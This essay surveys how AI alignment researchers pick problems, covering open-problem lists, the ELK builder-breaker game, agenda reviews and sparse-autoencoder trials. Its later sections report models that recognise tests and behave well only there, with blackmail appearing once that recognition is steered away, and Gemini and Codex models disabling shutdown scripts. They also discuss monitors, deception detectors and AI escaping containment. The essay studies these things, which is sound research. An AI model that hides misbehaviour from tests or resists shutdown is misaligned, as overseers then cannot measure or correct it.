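An influential early list of problems for other researchers to choose from is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Schulman and three others. It describes five problems using an imaginary cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. In 2021 Schulman and Carlini, who both choose their own problems very deliberately, wrote a successor, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", with Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt.

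The 2021 paper was for academics, and Hendrycks later reworked many of its problems for readers worried about human extinction. He included only problems that people can study by experimenting on machine learning systems and can make progress on without making AI more capable in general. He rated most of them from one to three dots for importance, neglect and tractability. For example, getting models to assert only what they believe has three dots for importance, three for neglect and two for tractability. He also listed criticisms of each problem, though he doesn't accept all of them.

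These ratings roughly match quantities in the earlier model of a standing list. Importance is like V, the value of a hit, and tractability is like p, the chance that a technique helps. Neglect indicates how few rivals will try the same technique. But Hendrycks rated problems for people who would start work soon, while the owner of a standing list can wait. He gave the problem of building AI systems that do original moral philosophy one dot for tractability. That makes it a poor project for a new student, but it could still be worth keeping on a list in case a suitable technique turns up.

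Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compiled its 2025 list of open problems by asking members of its Alignment Science team to describe problems they thought important, then sorting the answers into categories. It calls the list a "tasting menu" and doesn't claim that it is complete. Many of the entries are problems the company would like to see solved but doesn't have the capacity to work on.

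Most entries start with a question, such as when people can trust a model's written reasoning. A few also outline an experiment. One of these concerns systematic mistakes by the people who score a model's answers. Researchers would start with a correct way of scoring, deliberately add errors to it, and make sure the model understands the errors. Then they would train the model on the faulty scores, perhaps with some method meant to protect against them, and measure the result with the correct scores. A problem in this form is easy to keep on a standing list because anyone who learns of a new training method can try it in the experiment and see whether the model still exploits the errors.

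*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) covers one field, the study of the internal computations behind a neural network's behavior. Its 29 authors come from AI companies, universities and independent research groups. The paper reviews the field and groups its problems under methods, applications, and social and political questions. One methods problem is how to divide a network into parts that people can study separately, since its neurons and layers do not provide natural divisions. An application might be predicting what a model will do in an untested situation. The applications are problems in Rota's sense, while the methods are closer to unfinished techniques, so progress on one could give other researchers something to try on their own lists.

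Governments that pay for alignment research also publish lists of open problems. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, covers how the training process affects a model's behavior in new settings. Whoever wrote the list, a reader normally picks one or two problems to work on and has no reason to remember the others.

### Personal lists

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote a set of exercises in 2022 for making one's own list of problems. They begin with Hamming's question about the important problems in one's field. The reader sets a timer for at least two minutes, writes down answers, and then does the same for a series of variations: What would the field have achieved if it were perfect, and what stands in the way? What does the field need to measure but can't? Which idea seems central although nobody has managed to define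 it? Where are people working on things that only look as if they would help?

A researcher who was finishing a doctorate published a long set of answers. The researcher's barriers to progress included not knowing what an agent is, what alignment means, or whether the field's current concepts are on the right track. The researcher wrote "corrigibility" three times among the central ideas that nobody could define. An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The researcher also used the exercise to drop a problem. They had worked on penalizing AI systems for having too much impact on the world, and now considered this approach doomed, at least with current methods.

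Most of these answers are too vague for a quick trial and would produce many false leads. One was much more usable because a trial would clearly show whether a new training method had solved the problem. The researcher wanted to know how to make a simulated robot do between 2 and 10 jumping jacks, and thought this was harder than it should be.

Readers also argued about whether alignment meets Hamming's condition that a problem is important only if there is a reasonable attack on it. One pointed out that if the existing theoretical approaches didn't count as reasonable attacks, Hamming would have had to call alignment unimportant. The reply was that his scheme doesn't quite suit a field with no agreed basic theory. Researchers in such a field can try to do something that would be easy if they really understood what was going on, and learn from the attempt even if they fail. This makes a small,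 concrete problem worth listing even when nobody would care much about its solution.

In 2023, someone came closer to Rota's advice by asking for lists on an internet forum. They wanted to collect the questions that alignment researchers keep in mind while reading papers, then gradually fill in answers from what they read. One list in the replies includes the question of how to influence which of several methods a model uses to solve a task. The question has links to two papers and a forum post beside it, with notes such as "like this?" These notes look like a record of trials, though it's unclear whether any of the three helped. Another contributor expected to answer none of the questions on their own list.

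### Lists of objections

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives 43 numbered reasons for expecting AI much smarter than people to kill everyone. Some are technical arguments and others are complaints about the field. He uses several to reject many proposals at once. For example, he argues that training a system on an exact measure of success does not make it pursue that measure in new situations. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but they invented contraception. He thinks this point alone is enough to "trash entire categories" of proposals.

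Suppose a researcher finds a way to recognize deception from a model's internal activity, and proposes penalizing the model whenever signs of it appear. Yudkowsky's list includes the objection that this penalty partly trains the model to be honest and partly trains it to deceive in ways that are harder to detect. If the researcher drops the penalty and uses the detector only as an alarm, a different objection applies, which is that discovering that one system is planning to kill people does not show anyone how to build a more powerful system that isn't. The proposal has now failed twice, even though a working alarm would be progress for anyone whose standing list includes the problem of noticing deception.

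Vivek Hebbar turned Yudkowsky's list into an exercise for choosing whom to mentor. In 2022, people who wanted to work with him and Nate Soares of MIRI could pick a proposal and a specific task for the AI, then describe the training in as much detail as possible. They chose two or three of Yudkowsky's arguments and explained what each meant for that proposal, whether it was valid, and what loopholes it had. Then they suggested a way around one of the arguments. Applicants could instead design a system to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, assuming they had an infinitely fast computer. They had to write down every difficulty they noticed and the ideas that had failed. MIRI planned prizes of around $5,000 for excellent answers.

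Exercises like these guard against repeating an objection without checking that it applies. Yudkowsky wrote that reading the list can't turn someone into a core alignment researcher, because a core researcher must be able to write such a list unprompted. He may be too strict, but the experiments on hints give his view some support, since people made more use of hints on puzzles they had spent longer trying to solve.

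Researchers disagree about what belongs on such a list. One named five more problems off the top of his head in response to Yudkowsky, who answered that he had been trying to list more central difficulties. Another critic rejected the idea of a single alignment problem, arguing that if AI arrives as many separate services, each slightly more powerful than what came before, making it safe may resemble ordinary engineering, and many of the objections would no longer be persuasive.

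### The builder and the breaker

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), invents objections as he works. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this as a game in which a builder proposes a way of training an AI system and a breaker looks for a plausible case where it would fail.

In one example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. For each possible plan, it predicts what the vault's camera will show, and it carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake looks just as good on video as one that protects it. But if the system can predict the video correctly, it presumably has information about the swap. The problem is how to train the system to report it to people.

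The builder starts by adding a reporter, a component that answers questions about what is happening. People train it on easy cases where they know the answers and hope it will stay honest in harder ones. The breaker replies that the reporter might learn to say what a person watching the video would believe. In the easy cases, those answers would match the honest ones exactly, so training would reward both equally. In a hard case, such a reporter would say the diamond was safe because it looked safe on the video.

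Next the builder has a person operate the vault and try to fool other people, so that the operator can supply correct answers that onlookers would miss. The breaker imagines a reporter that gives the answers an extremely thorough person would reach. This reporter could also pass the training, but it would fail if the AI exploited a fact of physics that no human knows. The builder then brings in AI assistants to teach people the missing science. The breaker answers that an AI might acquire some knowledge through ordinary training much more efficiently than anyone could explain it, in which case the assistants could not keep up.

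In the last attempt in this series, the builder searches directly for the changes to people's understanding of the world that would best help them predict the video. The breaker points out that the resulting understanding might not include diamonds or robbers, so people could not use it to say whether the diamond was still there.

Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if it fails in a single case, even an unlikely one, because they want a method that works however powerful AI becomes. They worry that a method which depends on people outsmarting the AI could break down quickly, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also think the worst case may be easier to work on, since they can invent simple examples and test ideas on paper without waiting for experiments.

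But the breaker has to follow rules. In the breaker's story, the model must understand the question, give a clearly wrong answer, and know that the answer is wrong. The builder can ask for more detail and win the round by showing that the story is inconsistent. A critic suggested that the breaker could always win by saying that nobody fully controls how an algorithm will behave in new circumstances. Christiano replied that he wanted a description of how something bad happens.

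When ARC invited outsiders to propose solutions, it could describe a failing case for every strategy it had thought of, according to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*. These failures were useful because the builder learned from each one what the next proposal had to handle. A case that defeated every proposal could also help explain why the problem was hard.

### Helping with one problem or failing on none

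Rota's reader asks whether a new technique helps with any problem on the list, and Christiano's breaker asks whether a proposal fails in any case. A longer list makes a technique more likely to help with at least one problem, but makes a proposal less likely to survive every objection. With the earlier figures, a technique has about a 0.6% chance of helping with at least one of 12 problems. A proposal with a 90% chance of surviving each of 12 independent objections has a 28% chance of surviving them all, and with 43 objections the chance falls to about 1%.

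Mistakes also have different consequences. When the owner of a standing list misses a match, the problem stays unsolved, and a false lead wastes a few days. With a list of objections, small errors in judgment can eliminate nearly every proposal. If each of 43 objections has a 5% chance of wrongly eliminating a sound proposal, the proposal has only an 11% chance of surviving them all. Real objections overlap, so the actual chance is higher, but the risk of wrongful rejection is still a reason for the breaker's stories to be specific enough to check.

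Feynman's question is better for finding useful parts, while Christiano's is better for judging a whole system before anyone relies on it, especially when a failure would be irreversible. A detector that catches some deceptive models is worth having even if others get past it, but a researcher who demanded a complete solution would throw it away. Several partial safeguards can each be useful and still all fail in the same case, such as when a model knows exactly how people are monitoring it.

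Christiano uses both questions to some extent. He has written that he is always thinking about a stable of possible alignment strategies, along with stories about how each could fail. He can test a new strategy against the old failure stories, and vice versa. This is similar to Rota's advice, except that most of the ideas come from Christiano's own work rather than from his reading.

### One agenda and thirteen problems

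In its annual review of technical AI safety for 2025, Arb Research sorted the field into about 70 research agendas and guessed which of 13 alignment problems each would affect if it succeeded. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), gives the number of agendas for each problem. The problems come from *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023) by David Dalrymple, who also explained how his own proposal would deal with each one.

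Dalrymple's proposal is part of an agenda called Guaranteed-Safe AI. In this agenda, an AI system produces a plan or program with a mathematical guarantee that it meets a written safety specification, given a model of how the world works. People use only outputs whose guarantees have been checked. The table applies this agenda to each problem on the list.

| Problem | Agendas tagged | Guaranteed-Safe AI tagged? | Dalrymple's answer |
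|---|---|---|---|
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 | Yes | Specify only the absence of catastrophe and a few limited tasks |
| Corrigibility conflicts with pursuing a goal | 6 | No | Use a shutdown timer in place of a button |
| Preventing disaster takes dangerous capabilities | 1 | No | Accept this and govern them internationally |
| Goals learned in training go wrong in new situations | 29 | Yes | Prove properties for all situations, including untested ones |
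| Most goals give an AI reasons to seek power | 8 | No | Cap the score and penalize changes to the world |
| The necessary plans are too complex to understand | 0 | No | People check the specification and software checks the plan |
| Superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 | Yes | Audit specifications, not how good a plan looks |
| Superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 | No | Prove that the computing environment is secure |
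| People can't bargain as equals with superintelligence | 3 | Yes | Keep it contained and take out only limited plans |
| Humanlike minds may not be safe | 3 | No | Don't rely on them |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe system first | 3 | No | Enforce global limits on computing power |
| A contained AI might escape | 8 | Yes | Limit the complexity of plans and access to the hardware |
| The process should be fair to everyone | 4 | No | Look for a bargain among all stakeholders |

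The reviewers gave the agenda five tags, while Dalrymple had an answer to all 13 problems. This is partly because they were tagging a family of projects and he was describing one, and partly because several of his answers are political, such as limits on computing power. But these reasons don't explain the zero for plans too complex to understand. The agenda could easily have had that tag, since one of its main attractions is having software check plans that people can't follow. A zero in the table therefore doesn't mean that nobody has an idea for solving the problem.

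A tag also applies only if the agenda succeeds. In a discussion of his list, Dalrymple agreed with a critic that the hard part is finding a framework for combining scientific models of the world at different levels of detail. If nobody finds one, the agenda may not merit any of its five tags. Arb Research says that its reviewers are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent only about two hours on each entry.

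A technique that succeeds on a problem might only move the difficulty elsewhere. Dalrymple avoids specifying human values by specifying the absence of catastrophe, which he admits is still hard. A reader asked about AI-generated propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane. To rule this out, someone would seemingly have to define which kinds of persuasion are harmful, which again requires specifying human values. Dalrymple replied that his system would be largely unable to manipulate people because, in its model of the world, human behavior would be largely unpredictable. The reader still wanted to know how the system could avoid interfering with people while carrying out its tasks.

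The counts also don't reflect how many people work on an agenda or how ambitious it is. Arb Research estimates that one agenda, improving models by adjusting their outputs, occupies the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff, but it still counts only once. Guaranteed-Safe AI and the monitoring of models' written reasoning both have the tag for fooling human supervisors, though the reviewers classify the first as aimed at the worst case and the second as aimed at an average case, where the written reasoning is mostly reliable.

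Only six agendas are tagged with corrigibility, and most of them are theoretical. An agenda that includes tests of whether models resist shutdown lacks this tag, though its results would surely interest anyone working on the problem. A researcher looking for techniques to try on corrigibility therefore has reason to read beyond those six.

The table has 128 tags across about 70 agendas and 13 problems, or roughly one for every seven agenda-problem pairs. That is far more than the one match in 2,000 trials assumed earlier, mainly because people design alignment agendas with such problems in mind, whereas most techniques that someone with a standing list comes across were designed for something else. The reviewers also counted what an agenda would do if it worked, which is a much easier test to pass than making progress on a problem now.

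### Looking for a hit

Alignment researchers often repeat Hamming's question, but none seems to have published an account of keeping a fixed list for years and trying each new technique on it. There also seems to be no clear record of a technique from elsewhere solving a problem that an alignment researcher had left dormant.

The nearest case comes from an ARC researcher's later account of the work there. ARC wants to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically by analyzing its internal structure, because a rare disaster might never show up in tests. Its methods have worked best on simple artificial inputs, such as random numbers that follow a known pattern. For a long time ARC did not know how to approach real inputs, like the questions people type into a chatbot, and it spent very little time on them. Then, within a few months, the problem turned into a series of well-defined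 technical questions.

In Hamming's terms, ARC now had an attack on a mostly dormant problem. The progress came from ARC's own work on estimation, though, and when the account appeared nobody had started on the new questions. ARC also hopes to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, but nobody has turned this into a precise mathematical conjecture, and the problem is now mostly "on the back burner".

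The lack of recorded hits is only weak evidence against keeping a list. In the earlier model, a given problem takes ten years on average to match a new technique, and most of these lists are younger than that. Alignment researchers also rarely publish anything like Carlini's file, so a technique could have solved someone's old problem without the paper mentioning that the problem was old.

### Crowded problems and old ratings

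Shared lists could lead everyone to the same few problems. In the 2025 review, three of the 13 problems account for 79 of the 128 tags: specifying values, goals that go wrong in new situations, and fooling human supervisors. Many agendas affect these broad problems, so the figure doesn't prove that they are overcrowded. But the people who make the lists admit to favoring some problems over others. Arb Research says it mostly captures problems people can already write papers about. Christiano, in *AI alignment topics*, a list of work he might fund, warned of a bias toward topics he considers important. Yudkowsky was harsher, claiming that almost everyone in the field picks problems on which they can appear to succeed.

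A list can also draw people away from problems that many others already work on. Hendrycks wrote only "Nothing" when describing what researchers were doing to automate moral philosophy. Anthropic's list likewise points to work that the company can't take on itself.

Crowding also matters less if the aim is to get the problem solved, no matter who solves it. Three equally alert rivals make the owner much less likely to be first to notice a match, but they raise the chance that somebody notices it from 60% to 97%, if all four judge independently. However, all four may spend days on the same false leads. ARC's researcher suggests reducing this duplication by giving academics in different fields different versions of a problem. For example, one could extend an estimation method to the type of network behind current language models, and another could apply it to a system from physics.

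Lists also go out of date, but the problems on them can outlast the ratings and examples. In 2022 Hendrycks gave honesty in AI the highest rating for neglect, and correctly predicted that this would soon change. By 2025 Arb Research could name 17 people working on lie detectors for AI models. A student relying on the old rating would have expected very little competition, although the problem of getting models to assert only what they believe was still open. Anthropic illustrated one kind of monitoring with GPT-3.5 checking code written by GPT-4. Developers have since replaced both models, but they still need to know whether a weaker model can catch a stronger one misbehaving.

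Arb Research revises its classification of agendas every year and moves inactive ones to a section called the Graveyard, but it still used Dalrymple's 2023 list for the 13 problems. So someone who copies a problem from a published list can probably keep it for years, but should check every year or so who else is working on it and what they have tried.

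## Interpretability methods tried on safety problems

Unlike the rest of alignment, interpretability has a public record of researchers trying a new technique on existing problems. The technique is the sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding recognizable concepts inside a neural network. It attracted wide attention in 2023, and many researchers then spent a year or more refining it. Safety researchers already wanted to catch harmful requests, remove dangerous knowledge from models and uncover hidden goals. By 2025 several groups had tried sparse autoencoders on such problems and published both their failures and their successes.

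### Features and probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, because a network seems to pack more concepts into a layer than the layer has neurons, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt at a problem on the list by Sharkey and colleagues, how to divide a network into parts that people can study separately. Researchers train the autoencoder, which is itself a small network, to rewrite each list of activations, x, as a sum of features:

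x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each f is the strength of that pattern in the current text. There may be 16,000 to a million features. Training penalizes both a poor match to x and the use of many features at once, so only a tiny fraction are active for any one word. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as mentions of living rooms. Researchers don't have to decide in advance which concepts to look for.

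A linear probe is simpler than an autoencoder but needs labeled examples. To detect harmful requests, researchers collect harmful and harmless examples, record the model's activations on each, and fit a weight for each activation. The weighted sum of a new request's activations is its score. A probe detects only what somebody thought to label. Researchers can also fit a probe to an autoencoder's features and compare it directly with one fitted to the raw activations.

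### Harmful requests in disguise

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of Google DeepMind's interpretability team made this comparison for harmful requests. The team had been judging autoencoders by how closely they reproduced the activations with a given number of active features. It could improve that score but did not know what the improvements were useful for. So it looked for a task that other people cared about and that had an objective result, and chose one where it thought autoencoders had an advantage.

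A probe limited to a few meaningful features was expected to handle unfamiliar disguises better than one that uses all the activations. A probe that uses all the activations can learn accidental patterns in its training examples that mislead it on new ones, and a probe with only a few features should have less opportunity to do so.

The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts given to Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Some of the harmful prompts came with jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying. Other prompts looked harmful but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in a nasty sentence. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that had not appeared in training.

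The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. Probes that combined about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

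The team tested whether the autoencoders were losing information by fitting a linear probe to their reconstructions of the activations. On unfamiliar prompts, this lowered the AUC by 0.048 for the original autoencoder and by 0.039 for one with the extra training, so both were discarding information that the detector needed.

The autoencoders did help in one unplanned way, by exposing flaws in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating the two kinds of prompt turned out to respond to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and similar flaws, which presumably also kept the linear probe from learning the same shortcuts. The final comparison therefore understates how useful the autoencoders were.

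### One technique on 113 tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a much broader test with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had run on the front page or whether a named athlete played basketball. For each task, they tried five standard methods, including ordinary linear probes, and kept the one that did best on validation examples. They then repeated the selection with autoencoder probes added to the candidates, and checked both selections on fresh data.

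Autoencoder probes were selected for their validation scores on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them to the options slightly lowered the average result on fresh data. At least some of the 14 selections must have been due to luck. Reporting only those tasks and their validation scores would have made the technique look successful on all 14. Anyone who tries a technique on a long list of problems and remembers only the ones where it seemed to work could be misled in the same way.

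The autoencoders did no better in harder conditions, where the researchers had expected them to be most useful, such as with as few as two training examples or with up to half the labels scrambled. In some of these conditions, autoencoder probes were selected on as many as 40 tasks, but with no average gain. In eight tasks, the test examples differed systematically from the training ones, for example because they were in another language or had cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Ordinary probes generally did better on these tasks too.

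These two negative results are only partly independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, which relied mainly on the same family of autoencoders, applied to the same layer of two versions of Gemma 2. A defect in those autoencoders could have spoiled both experiments. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on a Llama model with autoencoders from another group. Smith and colleagues also cite others' failed attempts to use autoencoders to remove knowledge from models and steer their behavior, and a test by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deception better.

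### Problems that suited autoencoders better

Some results favored autoencoders. Anthropic researchers found that autoencoder features had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology when combined across a whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues matched that kind of gain with a more flexible ordinary probe. A later study by Nguyen and colleagues found autoencoders better at spotting personal information, but worse when the data was only in English.

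The clearest successes came when researchers did not know what they were looking for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using autoencoders to study why models make up facts when they came across features that were active when the model had information about the person or thing in question. By strengthening or weakening these features, they could make the model invent an answer or respond that it did not know one. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected explanations but do worse than simple methods when the researcher can already name the concept.

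Detecting harmful intent was probably a poor problem to start with, since anyone who can label harmful prompts can train a probe to do it. A better choice might be working out why a model put a security flaw into important code when nobody has a good guess. Someone who keeps a list of problems would want both kinds on it, because a technique that fails on one may help with the other.

### A larger goal and a test for today

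Disappointment with autoencoders was one reason the team changed how it chooses all its work. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, recommends starting from a larger goal on the way to safe advanced AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when people test them. The team calls this goal a North Star. The models that matter most do not exist yet, so the researcher needs a proxy task, a measurable task on a current model that tracks the larger goal. The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would convince the researcher that they had made progress toward the goal.

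The researcher then tries the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, or fitting a probe, and develops a new one only if these fail.

The team also allows research that starts from curiosity. It advises choosing a setting where useful discoveries are likely and working to a time limit, which is about two weeks for its own members. By the end, the researcher should have found a proxy task to check what they think they have learned. Correctly predicting the effect of a particular intervention is enough. A researcher who hasn't found a proxy task can extend the time once, but should otherwise move on.

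The team's main example is the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and behaved well in them. Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey compared its activations on a prompt describing a test with those on a prompt describing a conversation with a real user. They then subtracted the difference from the activations while the model worked. This method, known as steering, raised the measured rate of misalignment to about 8%.

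This exposed a broken test, but 8% may not be how often the model would misbehave in real use. The subtracted pattern could contain something related to misbehavior, a possibility the team raises but doubts. The measured rate also depends on which pattern researchers subtract, because Lindsey's group found several that stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it attempt blackmail, one of the behaviors they were watching for.

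The example also fits the proposal less well than it seems to. According to Google DeepMind, the work began when Lindsey's group wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward treating the situation as real. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. Aiming for a high rate of misalignment would have been harmful here, because the group wanted an accurate measurement. The DeepMind team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgment and early access to new models, so it can explore more freely than most.

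The team's work on shutdown is a better example of trying simple methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of math problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it treated the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown as conflicting. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Interpreting its activations would have taken much more work. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

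### How this differs from favorite problems

The Google DeepMind team chooses problems that are important for safety, that interpretability researchers have some advantage in solving, and that are suitable for experiments on current models. Rota's reader, by contrast, chooses problems they like. The team commits to an outcome before choosing a method, as Schulman's goal-driven researcher does.

Rota left readers to judge for themselves whether a technique helps, and the team's advice adds the most here. Someone whose favorite problem is detecting deception might spend an hour with a paper on autoencoders and conclude that the technique seems promising. A proxy task would require building a detector and comparing it with a simple probe. The added rigor is worth having because autoencoders seemed promising to a large part of the field for more than a year.

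Rota's reader tries each new technique on every problem, while the team takes one problem and tries every available technique on it, starting with those that take the least effort. Rota's reader tries techniques only as they appear, but the one that worked for Sonnet 4.5 was already familiar. Someone who adds a problem to their list should therefore try the old, simple methods on it at that point.

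The proposal leaves room for problems that can't be worked on yet. The team thinks it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words, but sees little point in working on this yet because it is so unsure what such models will look like. Researchers had also discussed for years whether models would recognize tests, but saw only minor signs of it before 2025. New models then made that problem workable without any new technique. An alignment researcher who keeps a list of problems should therefore go through it when a new model appears, as well as when a new method does.

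At two weeks per trial, someone could complete about 24 trials in a working year, compared with the 2,400 one-minute checks in the earlier model of a list. A researcher could use quick checks to choose which pairs deserve two weeks, and the proxy task to decide whether to continue after that.

### Discoveries without a planned use

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to this way of choosing research in a comment on Google DeepMind's proposal. (The other commenters call him only Richard, but he refers to "coalitional agency", which is Ngo's theory, as his own.) He expects that asking how a project will be useful within ten years steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had invented the theories. Ngo wants more research that could reveal something fundamental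 about intelligence. He thinks that without that understanding, attempts to make models safer depend on luck and can easily do harm.

AI research offers a smaller example. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that the discovery of induction heads, a mechanism inside language models, led other researchers to better designs for a different kind of network. This supports Ngo's point that the uses of a discovery are hard to foresee. But this discovery was used to make AI more capable, which is what another commenter on the proposal worried about. Curiosity drove much of the progress that made AI dangerous, so more curiosity will not necessarily help with safety.

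Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered the proposal with the story of Galileo. In 1609 he heard about the Dutch spyglass, built his own within days, and soon improved it enough to show the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away. The senators saw its military value and doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, which he had no practical reason to do, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

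A reader objected that Galileo had struggled with the great scientific questions of his time for years, and pointed his telescope at the sky because he hoped it would help answer them. Bau agreed, and added more about Galileo's interest in whether the Earth moves around the Sun. With that correction, the story is close to Rota's description. Galileo had an old question in mind, heard of a new instrument made for another purpose, and tried it on the question. He needed a question, but not a practical use for the answer. Darwin was in the same position when he read Malthus. Both could have worked under a rule that every project must eventually face a test, but not under one that every project must serve a practical goal.

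The team accepts part of this criticism. Its members think some people should do undirected research, though they disagree about how much of it the field needs. But they expect too many researchers to choose it anyway, because it is the work they enjoy most. They describe the two-week limit as a time to check in, after which someone with new ideas or signs of progress can carry on. Rohin Shah, who worked on the harmful-intent study, told Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

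Ngo is probably right about the greatest discoveries, and Shah is probably right about most useful ones. Someone with a list of twelve problems can follow both. Two or three of the problems could be questions with no foreseeable use, since these take little time until a relevant technique appears. Following both is harder for a team that works on one project at a time, and the proposal is mostly advice for choosing that project.

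### When the test stops tracking the goal

Researchers also risk succeeding on a proxy task without getting any closer to the larger goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives people more carefully. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways that success on the task could fail to bring progress toward the goal, and to change the task when that happens.

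*Balancing rigor and utility*, a mostly favorable review of the proposal, objects that this does not explain how a researcher would notice that a proxy has stopped working. For example, Anthropic's alignment tests for Sonnet 4.5 were a proxy for good behavior in real use, and they had stopped working. A score of exactly 0% was suspicious enough to investigate, but people might well have taken a fall from 8% to 4% for an improvement in the model. One precaution is to keep a second measure that researchers never try to improve, and to investigate whenever the two disagree.

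*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that proxy tasks crowd out understanding. It says the proposal compares interpretability with methods that take less work, so researchers will continue whatever does best, even if it teaches them nothing about how the model works. The critique's example is a recent method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The method's developers acknowledge that the description may include things that are not in the activations, so the method could do well on a benchmark and still give a false account of why a model did something.

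The critic's point is a good one for people who want to understand neural networks, but someone trying to solve a particular safety problem loses nothing if a better prompt works and the autoencoder goes unused. A companion post to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) supports this second view, arguing that the field should judge its findings partly by the decisions and interventions they make possible. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on the pragmatic approach, which should leave others free to work on understanding networks.

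### Methods that need longer

A promising method may also fail its early trials because it is immature. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the older aim of fully understanding how networks work, which the Google DeepMind team has given up. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, compares the pragmatic approach to fixing software by changing settings until the fault disappears. Without knowing why the fix works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. A full explanation would be more likely to remain valid for future systems, or at least to give some warning if it did not.

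In 2022 researchers explained one simple behavior of a small language model with a mechanism that involved over 1,500 channels in its attention layers. Gao's group has since explained behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The two results are not fully comparable, because Gao's group trained new models to be easy to understand, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Gao expects the method can be extended to existing models, but that is still a guess.

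A two-week trial on a safety problem would have detected none of this progress. Gao adds that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding researchers have devised. These measures can't show which technique is improving, so researchers need easier tests in the meantime. But if they choose the easier tests themselves, they may do what the Google DeepMind team did in 2024 and improve a number without knowing what it is useful for.

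One critic replied that full understanding is probably impossible, since an AI system contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. A supporter of Gao suggested calling a line of research promising if it could produce results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Few methods would fail that standard, so it is a poor guide for an individual. It makes more sense for a whole field, where some people can keep improving a technique while others wait to see whether it becomes useful.

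### After a failed trial

Sam Marks, who has used sparse autoencoders in his research, thinks the harmful-intent experiment revealed little about the method. Even an autoencoder that split the activations into exactly the right concepts might not produce a better detector than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tested the more general idea that detectors generalize better when they rely on a few understandable concepts. If that idea is wrong, improving the autoencoder will not help.

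The team replied that it had changed course because of a pattern of results, not one experiment. Several trials had failed, the autoencoders had many internal flaws, and the few successes seemed contrived or were all in discovery. A simple calculation supports relying on the whole pattern. Suppose someone is 50% confident that a technique is broadly useful, and that a useful technique would beat simple methods on 30% of the tasks people try and a useless one on 5%. One failure lowers that confidence only to 42%, while four independent failures lower it to 23%. The actual trials shared people and autoencoders, so they should count for somewhat less.

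This calculation is about whether to invest in the technique. The owner of a list has the narrower problem of whether to try it again on the same problem, and that depends on why it failed. Smith and colleagues offer several explanations, and suspect a mixture of them:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. In that case there is no reason to repeat the trial with a better autoencoder.
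- The autoencoder may represent the relevant concepts badly or miss some of them. A better one could then succeed, so the trial is worth repeating when the technique improves.
- Its features may represent accidental patterns as well as they represent real signs of harm. Someone would then have to go through the features and remove the misleading ones, which changes how to use the technique.

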